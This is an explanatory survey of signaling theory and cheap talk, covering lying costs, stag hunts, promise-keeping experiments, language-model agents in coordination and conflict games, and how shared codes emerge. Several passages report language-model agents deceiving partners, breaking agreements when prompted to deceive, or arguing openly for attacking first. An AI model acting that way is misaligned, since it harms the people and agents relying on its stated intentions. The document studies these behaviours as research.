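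Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of the claim in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. In one of their cases, a chick begs and a parent decides how much food, z, to give it. At ẑ, the amount that is best for the parent, the chick's benefit B(z) is still rising, so the chick would like more. T(z) is every other effect that begging for z has on the chick's fitness. Honest begging is stable if B + T peaks at ẑ, which requires T to have slope −B′(ẑ) there and B + T to curve downward.

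Neither requirement restricts the *level* of T at ẑ, which is what an honest chick loses or gains. It can be a cost, zero, or a benefit. If it is a benefit, begging is good for the chick whatever the parent does. If survival and reproduction multiply instead of adding up, the level affects the other two conditions, but honest signals can still be cost-free or beneficial. The result would explain why biologists often measured little cost in honest displays. Peacocks with longer trains, for example, take off faster than those with shorter ones.

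Defenders of costly signaling reply that the theory explains why honesty evolves at all, while a physical constraint that makes a signal hard to fake is only one mechanism for achieving honesty. They could also appeal to Grafen's assumptions that a bigger display always costs more and that the lowest-quality male displays nothing and bears no cost. Together, these assumptions imply that honest displays must be costly. Számadó and colleagues accept that deduction but object to presenting it as a law about all signals. The assumptions seem reasonable for many bodily displays, since a longer train takes more tissue to grow. They fit messages between programs less well, because a designer can impose a cost on false reports and none on true ones.

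Honest signals can be free, as they are for the simulated microbes in *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication*. Cooperating cells emit a baseline signal at no cost, while cells that fake it incur one. Liars appeared only when the costs of signaling and responding were both very low, and even then they remained extremely rare, although mutation could keep producing them.

### Penalties too small to stop every lie

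A penalty too small to prevent lying can still make messages partly informative. Suppose again that the parcel is at A with probability 0.3 and at B with probability 0.7, and that the scout earns 1 whenever the carrier drives to A. Cheap talk could never get the carrier to go there. Now let a report of "A" reduce the scout's payoff by 0.1 if true and 0.4 if false. Full honesty is not an equilibrium, because the scout would still gain 0.6 from a lie that the carrier believed.

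However, there is an equilibrium in which the scout sometimes lies. It always reports A when the parcel is there, and also does so in 3/7 of the cases when the parcel is at B, matching how often the prosecutor's investigation pointed to guilt. This again leaves the carrier indifferent, and it follows 40 percent of the reports of A and otherwise drives to B. A lie earns the scout 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 on average, so the scout is indifferent between lying and staying silent.

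Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger examined such partly honest "hybrid" equilibria in 2013 as an alternative to the handicap principle. In this example the messages carry about 0.28 bits of information, but the sender gets all the benefit, as the prosecutor did. The scout earns 0.3 on average when the parcel is at A.

Hybrid equilibria may also be easier to reach than fully honest ones. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated evolution in the Sir Philip Sidney game, where one animal decides whether to give a resource to another that may need it. When both hybrid and fully honest signaling were possible, evolution was far more likely to produce the hybrid. Training neural networks differs from simulated evolution, but the result is a reason to measure how often trained agents lie rather than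 assume they will reach the fully honest equilibrium.

### A price that grows with the lie

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added a price for exaggeration to the Crawford–Sobel model. On the road, let x be the position that the scout claims and θ the true one. The scout's payoff becomes

−(a − θ − b)² − k(x − θ)²,

where k sets the severity of the penalty. Truthful reporting still fails, because small lies are nearly free. Overstating the position by δ costs kδ², while moving a trusting carrier δ further along gains the scout about 2bδ. For small enough δ the gain is always larger.

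The scout therefore exaggerates and the carrier corrects for it. Let ρ(θ) be the position claimed by a scout that sees the parcel at θ. If the carrier can decode the claim, then passing for a parcel slightly further along gains the scout 2b per unit of distance and adds 2k(ρ − θ)ρ′ to its lying cost. These must balance, which gives

ρ′ = b / [k(ρ − θ)].

With b = 0.1 and k = 1, a scout that sees the parcel at 0.30 claims it is at about 0.40, and the carrier still stops at 0.30. The scout incurs the penalty for lying even though the lie misleads nobody. Telling the truth would leave the scout worse off, because the carrier would take a claim of 0.30 to mean about 0.20.

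Scouts near the end of the road have no room left to exaggerate, so those that see the parcel beyond about 0.86 all claim 1, and the carrier stops at 0.93. This pooling shrinks as k grows but never disappears. The carrier's expected loss is about 0.0002, compared with 0.0308 for the best single cheap-talk message at the same bias and 0.0087 when the scout chooses any stop up to 1 − b. Reports stay informative until the bias reaches k + 1/4, compared with 1/4 for cheap talk. These figures assume that low positions separate and high ones pool, a pattern that Kartik defends with a refinement related to D1.

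The penalty can come from random audits, from the work of falsifying records, or from a dislike of lying. Credulous receivers can have a similar effect. If the carrier takes claims literally with probability q, a scout that exaggerates by more than b risks sending the carrier past the scout's own favorite stop. This works like a penalty for lying with k = q/(1 − q), except that the claim with the smallest penalty is θ + b instead of the truth.

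### Burning money

Instead of paying for its lies, a scout could destroy money in public. Kartik (2005) explains in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* that, unlike a lie, burning a given amount costs the sender the same whatever it has seen. On the road, the payment can still reveal exactly where the parcel is. Suppose the scout burns 2bθ when the parcel is at θ. If it instead burned 2ba to pass for a scout that had seen the parcel at a, its payoff would be −(a − θ − b)² − 2ba, which is highest at a = θ. This works because a scout gains more from moving the carrier further along when the parcel is far away than when it is near.

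With b = 0.1, the scout burns 0.1 on average to achieve this, more than ten times what it spends on exaggeration in the example with k = 1. Its total expected loss is 0.11, against 0.093 under babbling, so it would be better off if the carrier ignored it. Burning achieves little if the scout can burn only small sums, since Kartik proves that the equilibria approach those of cheap talk as the maximum it can burn falls to zero. In Spence's market, burning money could not separate the types, because both value a higher wage equally.

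### Which costs separate artificial senders

A flat fee per message, or a computation that every sender must finish before posting, is a form of burned money. It keeps out senders who value the response less than the fee or the computation. That may reduce spam, but it does not deter a liar who stands to gain as much from the response as an honest sender does. Requiring a computation can also separate senders by the wrong trait. If some have cheaper hardware, their willingness to do the computation is evidence about their hardware and only weak evidence about whether their reports are true.

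A better-targeted approach is a deposit that the sender loses if a check exposes a false report. If a believed lie gains the sender g and a check exposes a false report with probability p, the deposit must be at least g/p. At that minimum, an honest scout whose camera errs with probability e loses the deposit with probability e × p, so its average loss is e × g per report. With g = 1, p = 0.25 and e = 0.05, the deposit is 4 and the honest scout loses an average of 0.05 per report. Less frequent checks require a larger deposit but do not raise this average loss. However, a large deposit may exclude honest senders that cannot afford it.

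The receiver also needs a reason to keep checking. If each check uses resources and the receiver expects every report to be true, it does better by not checking, and senders can gain from lying again. Wolitzky describes a similar result by Tommaso Denti for receivers that must use resources to observe a signal. If every type of sender sent the same signal, the receiver would stop looking at it, and some senders would then switch to the signal they preferred. A designer can avoid this by fixing the rate of checks in advance instead of leaving the decision to the receiver.

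The penalty must also affect whatever determines the sender's behavior. In reinforcement learning, fining the operator has no effect on the policy unless the fine also lowers the reward during training. A language-model agent with fixed weights can respond to a deposit only if its input mentions the deposit, and a designer would have to test whether mentioning it changes what the agent reports.

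## Adding a round of talk before agents act

So far, the scout's messages have described a fact, the position of a parcel. Agents also tell each other what they are going to do, though nothing forces them to do it. Pre-play communication is a round of cheap talk before the players choose their actions. It is most useful when agents act at the same time and each one's best action depends on what the others do.

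### When to believe a stated intention

Suppose two carriers can each drive to a heavy crate, which they can lift only together, or to a small parcel, which either can carry alone. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The game has one equilibrium in which both players hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare. Both players do better in the first, but a player that hunts stag alone gets nothing.

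Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out once the receiver believed it. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing because a receiver that believed it would hunt stag, which would make hunting stag the sender's best choice too. A message is self-signaling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true. Lo writes in *Language and Coordination Games* (2007) that Farrell thought receivers should believe any self-committing statement about a plan, while Robert Aumann thought the statement must also be self-signaling before receivers should believe it.

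Aumann made his case in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) with a stag hunt in which a hare hunter earns more if the other player hunts stag. Each player earns 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter earns 8 and the stag hunter 0. A player that plans to hunt hare therefore gains 1 by persuading the other to hunt stag. Players will say "stag" whatever they plan, so the message carries no information about their plans. Trusting it is risky, because hunting stag is the better choice only if the other player hunts stag with a probability above 7/8.

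Farrell and Rabin recognized the strength of this argument but suspected that talk would work anyway. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, points out that both views are consistent. A sender that expects the receiver to believe it earns 9 by keeping its word and only 8 by breaking it, so the outcome depends on what each player expects. Farrell suggested that Aumann's objection is compelling if a player chooses its action before its message, but that it is unclear whether the objection holds if the player chooses its message first.

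| Game | Message | Self-committing? | Self-signaling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting at one of two places, with different favorites | "I will go to A" | Yes | Yes |
| Stag hunt where hare always pays the same | "I will hunt stag" | Yes | Not strictly; a hare hunter gains nothing by lying |
| Aumann's stag hunt | "I will hunt stag" | Yes | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | "I will cooperate" | No | No |

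The game in the first row is known as the battle of the sexes. If one player announces a move, both do best to act on it, but if both announce at once, they may name different outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both defected. A promise to cooperate is therefore worthless between players that meet only once and care only about their own payoffs.

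### Four hunters instead of two

Researchers studying language-model agents have used a four-player stag hunt. Everyone earns 10 if all four hunt stag. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters earn 0. A hare hunter always earns 3. If q is the probability that the other three players all hunt stag, a player who hunts stag earns 10q on average, which is more than a hare hunter earns only if q is above 0.3.

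A threshold of 0.3 is harder to reach than it looks, because all three other players must hunt stag. If each does so independently with probability p, then q = p³, and p must exceed the cube root of 0.3, which is about 0.67. With ten players in the game, p would have to exceed 0.87. If each of the other three is as likely to hunt stag as hare, q is only 0.125 and hunting stag pays 1.25 on average.

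Talk can help by raising p and by making the players' choices depend on one another. Suppose all four players see the same four messages, and after any given set of messages either all of them hunt stag or none does. To hunt stag, a player then needs only a 0.3 chance that the others will too, since it no longer has to multiply three separate probabilities. Aumann's objection has little force in this version because a hare hunter earns 3 whatever the others do, so it has no reason either to mislead them or to be honest.

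### Experiments with stated intentions

Cooper and colleagues (1992) tested a two-player game of this kind, and Charness reports their results. A safe action paid 800 whatever the other player did. A risky action paid 1,000 if both players chose it and 0 otherwise. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players chose the risky action 0 percent of the time without messages, 53 percent when one player could announce an intention, and 90 percent when both could. Two announcements may have worked better because, with only one, the sender still has to guess whether the receiver trusts it.

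Clark, Kay and Sefton, in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, changed the payoffs to give players a reason to mislead. The safe action now paid 700 if both players chose it but 900 if the other player took the risk. With two-way messages, players announced the risky action 81 percent of the time and chose it 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without messages. Even after both had announced it, they carried it out only half the time, compared with 96 percent in a repeat of Cooper's game. Clark and his coauthors read this as support for Aumann. However, the new payoffs also made the risky action worthwhile only if the other player was at least 87.5 percent likely to choose it, up from 80 percent, so the greater risk may explain some of the caution.

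Charness got a more optimistic result with 252 participants in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds, one player in a pair marked "I intend to play A" or "B", and then both chose. Partners were anonymous and changed at random. He used three stag hunts, all with Aumann's incentive to mislead, and varied how likely a partner had to be to cooperate for cooperation to be the better choice, from 2/3 to 7/8. Senders announced the cooperative action 95 percent of the time, and both players then chose it in 282 of 315 cases. Overall, both cooperated in 84 to 88 percent of rounds, against 13 to 21 percent in the same games without messages. The riskiness of cooperating made no clear difference.

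One of Charness's games required the same 7/8 probability as Clark and his coauthors' game, so neither the risk nor the incentive to mislead can explain the poor result by itself. It may matter that Charness had only one player send a message, or that misleading the other player gained a smaller fraction of the top payoff, 10 out of 90 instead of 200 out of 1,000.

When Charness had senders record their action before their message, the benefit of talking largely disappeared, as Farrell had suggested it might. The order therefore also matters in the design of software agents. A program that chooses its action before composing its announcement is in the position Aumann described, while one that announces first can still treat the announcement as a reason to expect cooperation when it chooses.

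The messages did almost nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. Senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time but kept only about one in ten of those promises, and receivers were hardly fooled. Both players cooperated in only 2 of 90 rounds. When messages are this unreliable, past behavior may be a better guide. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich compared cheap talk with information about the other player's previous action. Both were better than no information, and which one helped more depended on the game.

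### Why conversation also helps in dilemmas

Freer conversation raises cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) pooled experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found that discussion raised cooperation by 40 percentage points or more. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) estimated the average effect at 1.01 standard deviations, with an effect of 1.21 for face-to-face talk and 0.46 for written messages.

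Coordination cannot explain this. In a stag hunt, learning that a partner will cooperate gives a player a reason to cooperate too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the player still earns more by defecting, so people who keep their word must have some reason other than money.

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) proposed in *Promises and Partnership* that people keep promises to avoid guilt. In their experiment, player A could end the game with $5 for each player or trust player B. If trusted, B could take $14 and leave A nothing, or take $10 and give A a five-in-six chance of $12. Letting B write to A first raised the share of Bs who chose the generous option from 44 to 67 percent, and the share of As who trusted B from 56 to 74 percent. In their explanation, a promise raises A's expectations, and B dislikes disappointing them.

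B may instead dislike breaking a promise, whatever A expects. Vanberg (2008) separated the two motives in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* by switching some partners after the messages and telling only the person making the decision. The new partner had received a promise from another participant and expected just as much. People kept their own promises more often than they honored another participant's, which supports promise-keeping over guilt about expectations as the motive.

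Another possible explanation is that people who have talked come to treat each other as members of one group. This would fit the stronger effect of talking face to face. But face-to-face conversations also contain more promises and give people more evidence about each other's character, so the comparison doesn't show that group identity is the cause. In Charness's stag hunts, an anonymous mark on a slip of paper was enough for players to coordinate, even though they had hardly any chance to develop a group feeling.

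Coordination is the only one of these explanations that applies to any agent that pursues its payoff. But a language model learns from text in which people make and keep promises, so it may do the same. Experiments can test how far it does.

### Language-model agents in the stag hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou found that letting each of four language-model agents broadcast a single word raised cooperation in the stag hunt from 0 to 96.7 percent. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) tested how easily that cooperation breaks down. Their main group was Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, which played five rounds with the payoffs worked out above. Each agent saw the words from the current round and the full history of earlier ones. Without an adversary, all four hunted stag in 77 percent of rounds.

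The researchers then replaced one agent with a script that always broadcast "stag" and then hunted hare, which made the reward of 10 impossible. The other agents hunted stag 98 percent of the time in the first round, 43 percent in the second and still 38 percent in the fifth. They averaged 1.5 points a round, half of what they would have earned by always hunting hare. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama usually kept hunting stag. The models that kept hunting stag averaged 0.45 points a round, and the others averaged 2.42.

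An adversary that hunted hare only half the time was harder for the other three agents to handle. If they had always hunted stag, they would have averaged 5 points a round, more than the 3 available from hare. They actually averaged 2.37, because they hunted stag too often to be safe but too seldom to succeed as a group. A single lie is not enough for an agent to judge whether stag is still worth the risk, so it needs to estimate how often each speaker does what it says.

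GPT-4o's behavior varied with group size, although El Mir and colleagues call the difference between persistent and defecting models stable. In groups of four, GPT-4o switched permanently in all 27 trials where it faced an adversary, but in groups of five and six it did so in only 10 of 27. It also sometimes hunted hare in the first round, before anyone had lied. In one such case, it wrote in its reasoning that differences in capitalization among the players' words might indicate uncertainty.

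The researchers also limited whose words each agent could read. In a ring, each agent saw the words of its two neighbors. In a star, a central agent saw every word and the others saw only the central agent's. When the prompt did not mention these limits, all four agents hunted stag in 100 percent of rounds in the ring and 80 percent in the star, but when it described them, the rates fell to 5 percent and zero. El Mir and colleagues conclude that the agents failed because they reasoned about hidden messages, not because they lacked information.

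The prompts do not isolate that cause. Those that described the limits also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and a question about whether it was safe to cooperate. The other prompts left out both the limits and the number of players, so an agent that sees two words might assume that it is in a three-player game, where each of the others needs to cooperate with a probability of only 0.55. Leaving out the number seems to matter even when every word is visible, since group cooperation was 77 percent when the prompt included it and 100 percent when it did not. Still, the results show that a small change in what agents know about the channel can matter more than the messages they lose.

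### Steadier play in small models

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, asked whether messages make an agent's actions more consistent from one round to the next. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2). Pairs of agents played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or one of two other games. The prompt framed the game neutrally or in terms of business, the environment, social life, teamwork or international relations. In the runs with messages, each agent could send one sentence before acting. The researchers ran 100 pairs for every combination of model, game and framing, with and without messages.

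Messages reduced how often agents switched from their previous action, from 63.8 to 18.9 percent. Of the 96 combinations, 71 became significantly steadier. The five that became less steady were Falcon in two games and Gemma in three, all with social or team framings. Agents also moved toward the action that is better for both if both choose it, and average payoffs rose in every game.

The large average mostly reflects odd behavior by two models, Qwen and Granite. Without messages, they switched actions in more than 90 percent of transitions, even in a game where one action was always better. Messages largely stopped this mechanical alternation. In the stag hunt, Qwen's switching fell from 93.3 to 10.1 percent, but Gemma's fell only from 16.7 to 11.5 percent and Falcon's hardly changed.

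Some of the effect has little to do with what the partner says. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games with a different final message and measured the change in the probability of switching. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Irrelevant text reduced it by 7.4 points, but the same text presented as the partner's message increased it by 8.2 points. For Falcon, irrelevant text had about the same effect as the real message. A designer who sees steadier play after adding a channel should try meaningless messages as a control before concluding that the agents have exchanged intentions.

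The partner's past actions also changed how the models responded to its messages. If the partner had just chosen the mutually beneficial action, a self-serving message increased Gemma's expected switching by 11.9 points compared with a message about mutual benefit. If the partner had chosen the other action, the self-serving message decreased it by 24.3 points. An earlier study, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), used only the prisoner's dilemma and measured how smoothly average cooperation changed over ten rounds. Messages helped in most combinations there too, and they helped most in models that were erratic without them.

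### Talk between rivals

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a war-and-peace game with the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma. In each period, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing. An agent does best by attacking a peaceful opponent, second best under mutual peace, third best under mutual attack, and worst when it is attacked while peaceful. The game ends after any attack or after ten periods, though the agents did not know about the ten-period limit. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games per condition. War broke out in 65 percent of games without communication and in 42.5 percent when agents could post public messages. Sonnet never went to war with or without messages, while GPT-5 Mini's rate fell by 45 percentage points when messages were allowed.

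Chupilkin attributes the decline to signaling and reciprocity, but the timing makes that doubtful. Agents could not read a message until the period after it was posted. Of the 52 wars without communication, 51 began in the first period, as did 33 of the 34 wars with it. Almost all of the difference therefore arose before any agent had read a message, so the messages' content cannot explain it. The prompt's mention of a public channel, or the prospect of using one later, may instead have made agents less likely to attack.

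Nearly all the wars that disappeared were mutual. Simultaneous attacks fell from 27 to 7, while one-sided attacks rose from 25 to 27, so an agent that expected peace was about as likely as before to be attacked. When Chupilkin told agents that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. A known end date therefore had a larger effect than the communication channel.

In longer games, talk has more time to affect play. An early milestone was Meta's Cicero (2022), which combined a language model with strategic planning to reach human-level play in *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayal. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simpler conquest game designed to put more weight on negotiation. Four players compete for 12 territories, each with a secret objective, and only one can win. They can make private, unenforced deals in conversations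 of up to eight messages. The artificial players included frontier and weaker models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families.

The agents won 22.2 percent of games from 162 starting positions, while an agent barred from negotiating won only 12.3 percent. Being left out of talks therefore lowers an agent's chance of winning, but because every game has one winner, this result cannot show that talk benefits the players as a group. Agents carried out about 70 percent of their agreements. In a separate comparison, human players kept 65 percent of theirs, a difference that was not statistically significant. But people won 41.5 percent of games, against 22.0 percent for the average agent from the same positions. People made simpler deals and rarely promised troops to an opponent.

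Prompting an agent to deceive when necessary raised its win rate to 32.7 percent and lowered the share of agreements it kept to 62 percent. Prompts to bargain harder or to ask for more military support did almost as well, at 30.9 percent each, so most of the gain did not require more lying. In all these tests, the opponents had no special instructions and could not adapt over many games.

### What ordinary language adds and brings with it

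A fixed signal such as "B" can only name an action, but in ordinary language an agent can also make an offer that depends on the other's reply or propose a rule for both sides. In its standard message in the war-and-peace game, GPT-5 Mini said that it would do nothing this period and asked whether the opponent would do the same. GPT-5 proposed that each side announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" one period before attacking. This rule is not self-committing, because an agent that wants to attack gains most by surprise and so has an incentive to skip the warning.

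Agents can also use messages to give reasons and suggest how to see the game. Sonnet cited completed periods of peace as evidence of trust, and Gemini often argued that both sides would gain from continuing. Such arguments can steer agents toward one of several equilibria, including the bad one, without changing any payoff. In a game between two GPT-5 agents, one answered a cooperative proposal by saying that attacking was the better choice and that it was attacking now. Chupilkin classified nearly half of GPT-5's public messages as open arguments for attacking or striking first.

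The same sensitivity to wording makes it hard to generalize results from one setting to another. The five reversals in the small-model experiments came from changing the story around the game while keeping the payoffs fixed. Results also depend on the language the agents use. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick play in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, with native speakers checking the translations. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages made Llama more cooperative in Arabic and in most English conditions but less cooperative in Vietnamese. They made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in all three languages.

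The pattern for Llama was different in the battle of the sexes, where talk should in theory help most. Messages helped or made no difference in Vietnamese, while in English and Arabic the agents often did slightly better without them. GPT-4o coordinated better over ten rounds when it could not talk. Each configuration of this game was run only ten times and the confidence intervals are wide, so the exact ranking of languages may not hold up. Still, a designer whose agents will negotiate in Vietnamese has good reason to test them in Vietnamese, both with and without messages.

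## How a shared code arises without prior agreement

A language-model agent that promises to hunt stag uses an existing human language, but two machines that start with meaningless symbols have none to use. They can't agree on a code by discussing it, because the discussion would itself require a code. The same puzzle arises for human language if words get their meaning by agreement, since people had no words with which to agree on the first ones. David Lewis argued in 1969 that a convention needs no explicit agreement, only parties who repeatedly face the same coordination problem and who each do best by following a pattern as long as the others do. His signaling game shows what such a pattern looks like, and later researchers asked whether simple agents would find one by trial and error.

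### Two states and two messages

Suppose the parcel is equally likely to be at site 1 or site 2, the scout can send A or B, and both agents again earn 1 if the carrier finds the parcel and 0 otherwise. Leaving chance aside, each has four possible rules, which give these average payoffs:

| Scout's rule | Carrier: A → 1, B → 2 | Carrier: A → 2, B → 1 | Carrier: always 1 | Carrier: always 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
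| Site 1 → A, site 2 → B | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Site 1 → B, site 2 → A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two pairs of rules that earn 1 are the signaling systems. They are equally good, so only convention determines what A means. Researchers who study this game often use the term "pooling equilibria" for its babbling equilibria, such as "always A" with "always 1". With three or more states, there are also partial pooling equilibria, in which messages distinguish some states but not others.

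### Learning with urns

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, studied a very simple learner. The scout has an urn for each site, which starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The carrier has an urn for each message, which starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. The scout draws a ball from the urn for the site it sees and sends the message marked on it. The carrier draws a ball from the urn for that message and drives to the site marked on it. Both then put their balls back. If the carrier finds the parcel, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it used; otherwise the urns stay as they were.

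At first, the agents succeed half the time at either site. Suppose that in the first round the parcel is at site 1, the scout draws A and the carrier draws 1. The scout's urn for site 1 now holds two As and one B, and the carrier's urn for A holds two 1s and one 2. The next time the parcel is at site 1, the chance of success is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18,

or about 0.61, where the first term is for message A and the second for B. Success at site 2 has become *less* likely, falling from 1/2 to 5/12, because the carrier now tends to take A to mean site 1. The overall chance of success therefore rises only from 0.5 to about 0.514. But if the agents do succeed at site 2, they are now more likely to have used B than A, by odds of three to two. One such success with B would make the chance of success 5/9 at both sites, so the overall chance would rise to about 0.556. An accident in the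 first round thus makes one of the two codes more likely to develop.

Argiento and colleagues proved that the success rate approaches 100 percent with probability 1, and that each code emerges half the time. The carrier's urns always mirror the scout's, so we only need to track the scout's two urns. Let x₁ₐ be the share of all the balls in these two urns that are A balls in the urn for site 1, and define x₁ᵦ, x₂ₐ and x₂ᵦ in the same way. The quantity x₁ₐx₂ᵦ − x₁ᵦx₂ₐ is zero when the scout uses the messages in the same proportions at both sites, which is pooling. Once the quantity is nonzero, learning tends to push it further from zero. Pooling is therefore unstable, and the random draws keep the agents from settling there. The theorem describes the long run and does not give the number of rounds the agents need.

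### Codes that get stuck

With three sites, the same learners can get stuck. Suppose the scout sends A for sites 1 and 2, and either B or C for site 3. The carrier picks site 1 or 2 at random when it hears A, and drives to site 3 when it hears B or C. The agents always succeed at site 3 and succeed half the time at the others, for an average of 2/3. B and C both mean site 3, so one of them could be used for site 2, but neither agent can raise the average by changing its behavior alone. If the scout alone started using B for site 2, the carrier would drive to site 3, and the average would fall to 1/2.

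Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that urn learning can end in codes like this one. The chance of success still rises on average over time, but it may level off below the maximum. To measure how often this happens, Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, ran 1,000 simulations of a million rounds each and counted a run as a failure if its success rate ended below 80 percent. The failure rate was 9.6 percent with three equally likely states, 21.9 percent with four and 59.4 percent with eight.

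Even the failed runs produced useful codes. The success rate approached about 2/3 in the failed runs with three states and about 3/4 in those with four. No run with eight states ended below 50 percent, whereas guessing would succeed one time in eight. A designer who checks only that agents do better than chance would therefore miss these failures.

Evolution can get stuck in a similar way. In the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in a very large population, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population's average. Simon Huttegger (2007) showed that with two equally likely states, almost every starting population ends up with a signaling system. But if one state is more likely than the other, some populations end up with receivers that always choose the act for the more likely state. Christina Pawlowitsch (2008) showed that with more than two states, some populations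 settle on partial pooling. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues point out in *Some dynamics of signaling games* that these partial codes use every message, so a mutant has no spare message to start a better code with.

### Mutation, penalties and forgetting

A partial code can still change, though, because the scout in the three-site example loses nothing by shifting between B and C for site 3. If it happens to stop using B, the carrier's response to B no longer matters, and B can become the word for site 2. Mutation can cause such changes. Huttegger and colleagues report that in a three-state model, a steady rate of mutation makes the resting points near partial pooling unstable. They warn that outcomes still depend on the mutation rates. In a model with two unequally likely states, the population can still settle into almost no communication if receivers mutate much less than senders.

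Learners can also avoid getting stuck with an imperfect code by giving less weight to past success. In basic urn learning, agents add balls but never remove them. Barrett and Zollman tried a version with eight states in which agents added two balls after a success and removed one after a failure. The share of runs that came close to perfect signaling rose from 40.6 to 88.8 percent.

They also tested forgetting in a psychological model of learning, with three states that had probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. When agents discounted their past experience by 0.1 percent a round, 36.4 percent of runs failed to reach a success rate of 93 percent. At 1 percent a round, no run failed and the average success rate was 98.6 percent. At 30 percent, again no run failed, but the average success rate fell to 93.7 percent because the agents kept forgetting what worked.

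Under the most forgetful rule that Barrett and Zollman studied, agents keep a choice after it succeeds and pick a new one at random after it fails. They proved that agents using this rule eventually reach a signaling system, no matter how many states there are or how unequal their probabilities. But one misread message can make both agents abandon a perfect code, and the failures that follow can move them further from it, so the rule would suit a reliable channel much better than a noisy one.

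Neural networks play larger versions of Lewis's game, often with images as the states, and they too can settle on partial codes.

### The secret handshake

An unused message can also move a population out of a bad convention about how to act. Arthur Robson described the mechanism, known as the secret handshake, in 1990. Take Aumann's stag hunt, in which each player gets a payoff of 7 if both hunt hare and 9 if both hunt stag. Suppose everyone hunts hare and ignores messages, and nobody sends X. A few newcomers then arrive who send X, hunt stag with anyone else who sends it, and hunt hare with everybody else. Existing members get 7 whoever they meet, while newcomers get 7 against existing members and 9 against one another. If newcomers make up a share m of the population, they average 7 + 2m and everyone else averages 7, so the newcomers spread.

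*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) reviews two ways the handshake can fail when newcomers use a message X to identify one another. If the existing population already uses every message, X does not identify the newcomers. The handshake also fails if the existing population's response to X leads the newcomers to act in a way that lowers their own payoff. A designer who wants agents to be able to replace a poor convention should therefore leave some messages unused.

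In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent can exploit the handshake by sending X and then defecting, which earns it more than the honest newcomers get. In Heller and Mohlin's model, agents can deceive others at a cost. An outcome that maximizes the total payoff lasts only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception, which is roughly the cost of being able to deceive divided by the chance that the deception works. Mutual stag hunting meets this condition because no agent gains by deviating, but cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma meets it only if deception is costly or often fails.

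Small populations can cooperate even without that protection. Huttegger and colleagues describe a model in which agents copy more successful agents and mutations are rare. With enough messages, the population may spend most of its time cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, although defection is the only equilibrium. In a cheap-talk game with no informative equilibrium, a small population spent 57 percent of its time communicating perfectly. Honest signaling was unstable, but the population entered it more easily than it left. These results are exceptions to Garrido-Merchán's claim that an informative protocol must be an equilibrium to survive.

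### Agreeing on names in a population

In a group of agents, different pairs may settle on different codes. Luc Steels studied this problem in the 1990s with artificial agents that built a shared vocabulary by playing language games. In 2006, Steels, Andrea Baronchelli and others published a minimal version called the naming game. At each step, a random speaker names an object to a random listener, inventing a name if it has none. If the listener already knows the name, both agents forget every other name for the object. Otherwise, the listener adds it to the names it knows.

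Names first pile up in the agents' lists, then local agreements begin to overlap, and finally one name quickly takes over. No agent sees the whole group or tries to bring it to agreement. According to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), when any agent can meet any other, the number of conversations N agents need to reach agreement is proportional to N^(3/2). A population 100 times larger therefore needs about ten times as many conversations per agent.

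### Conventions among language-model agents

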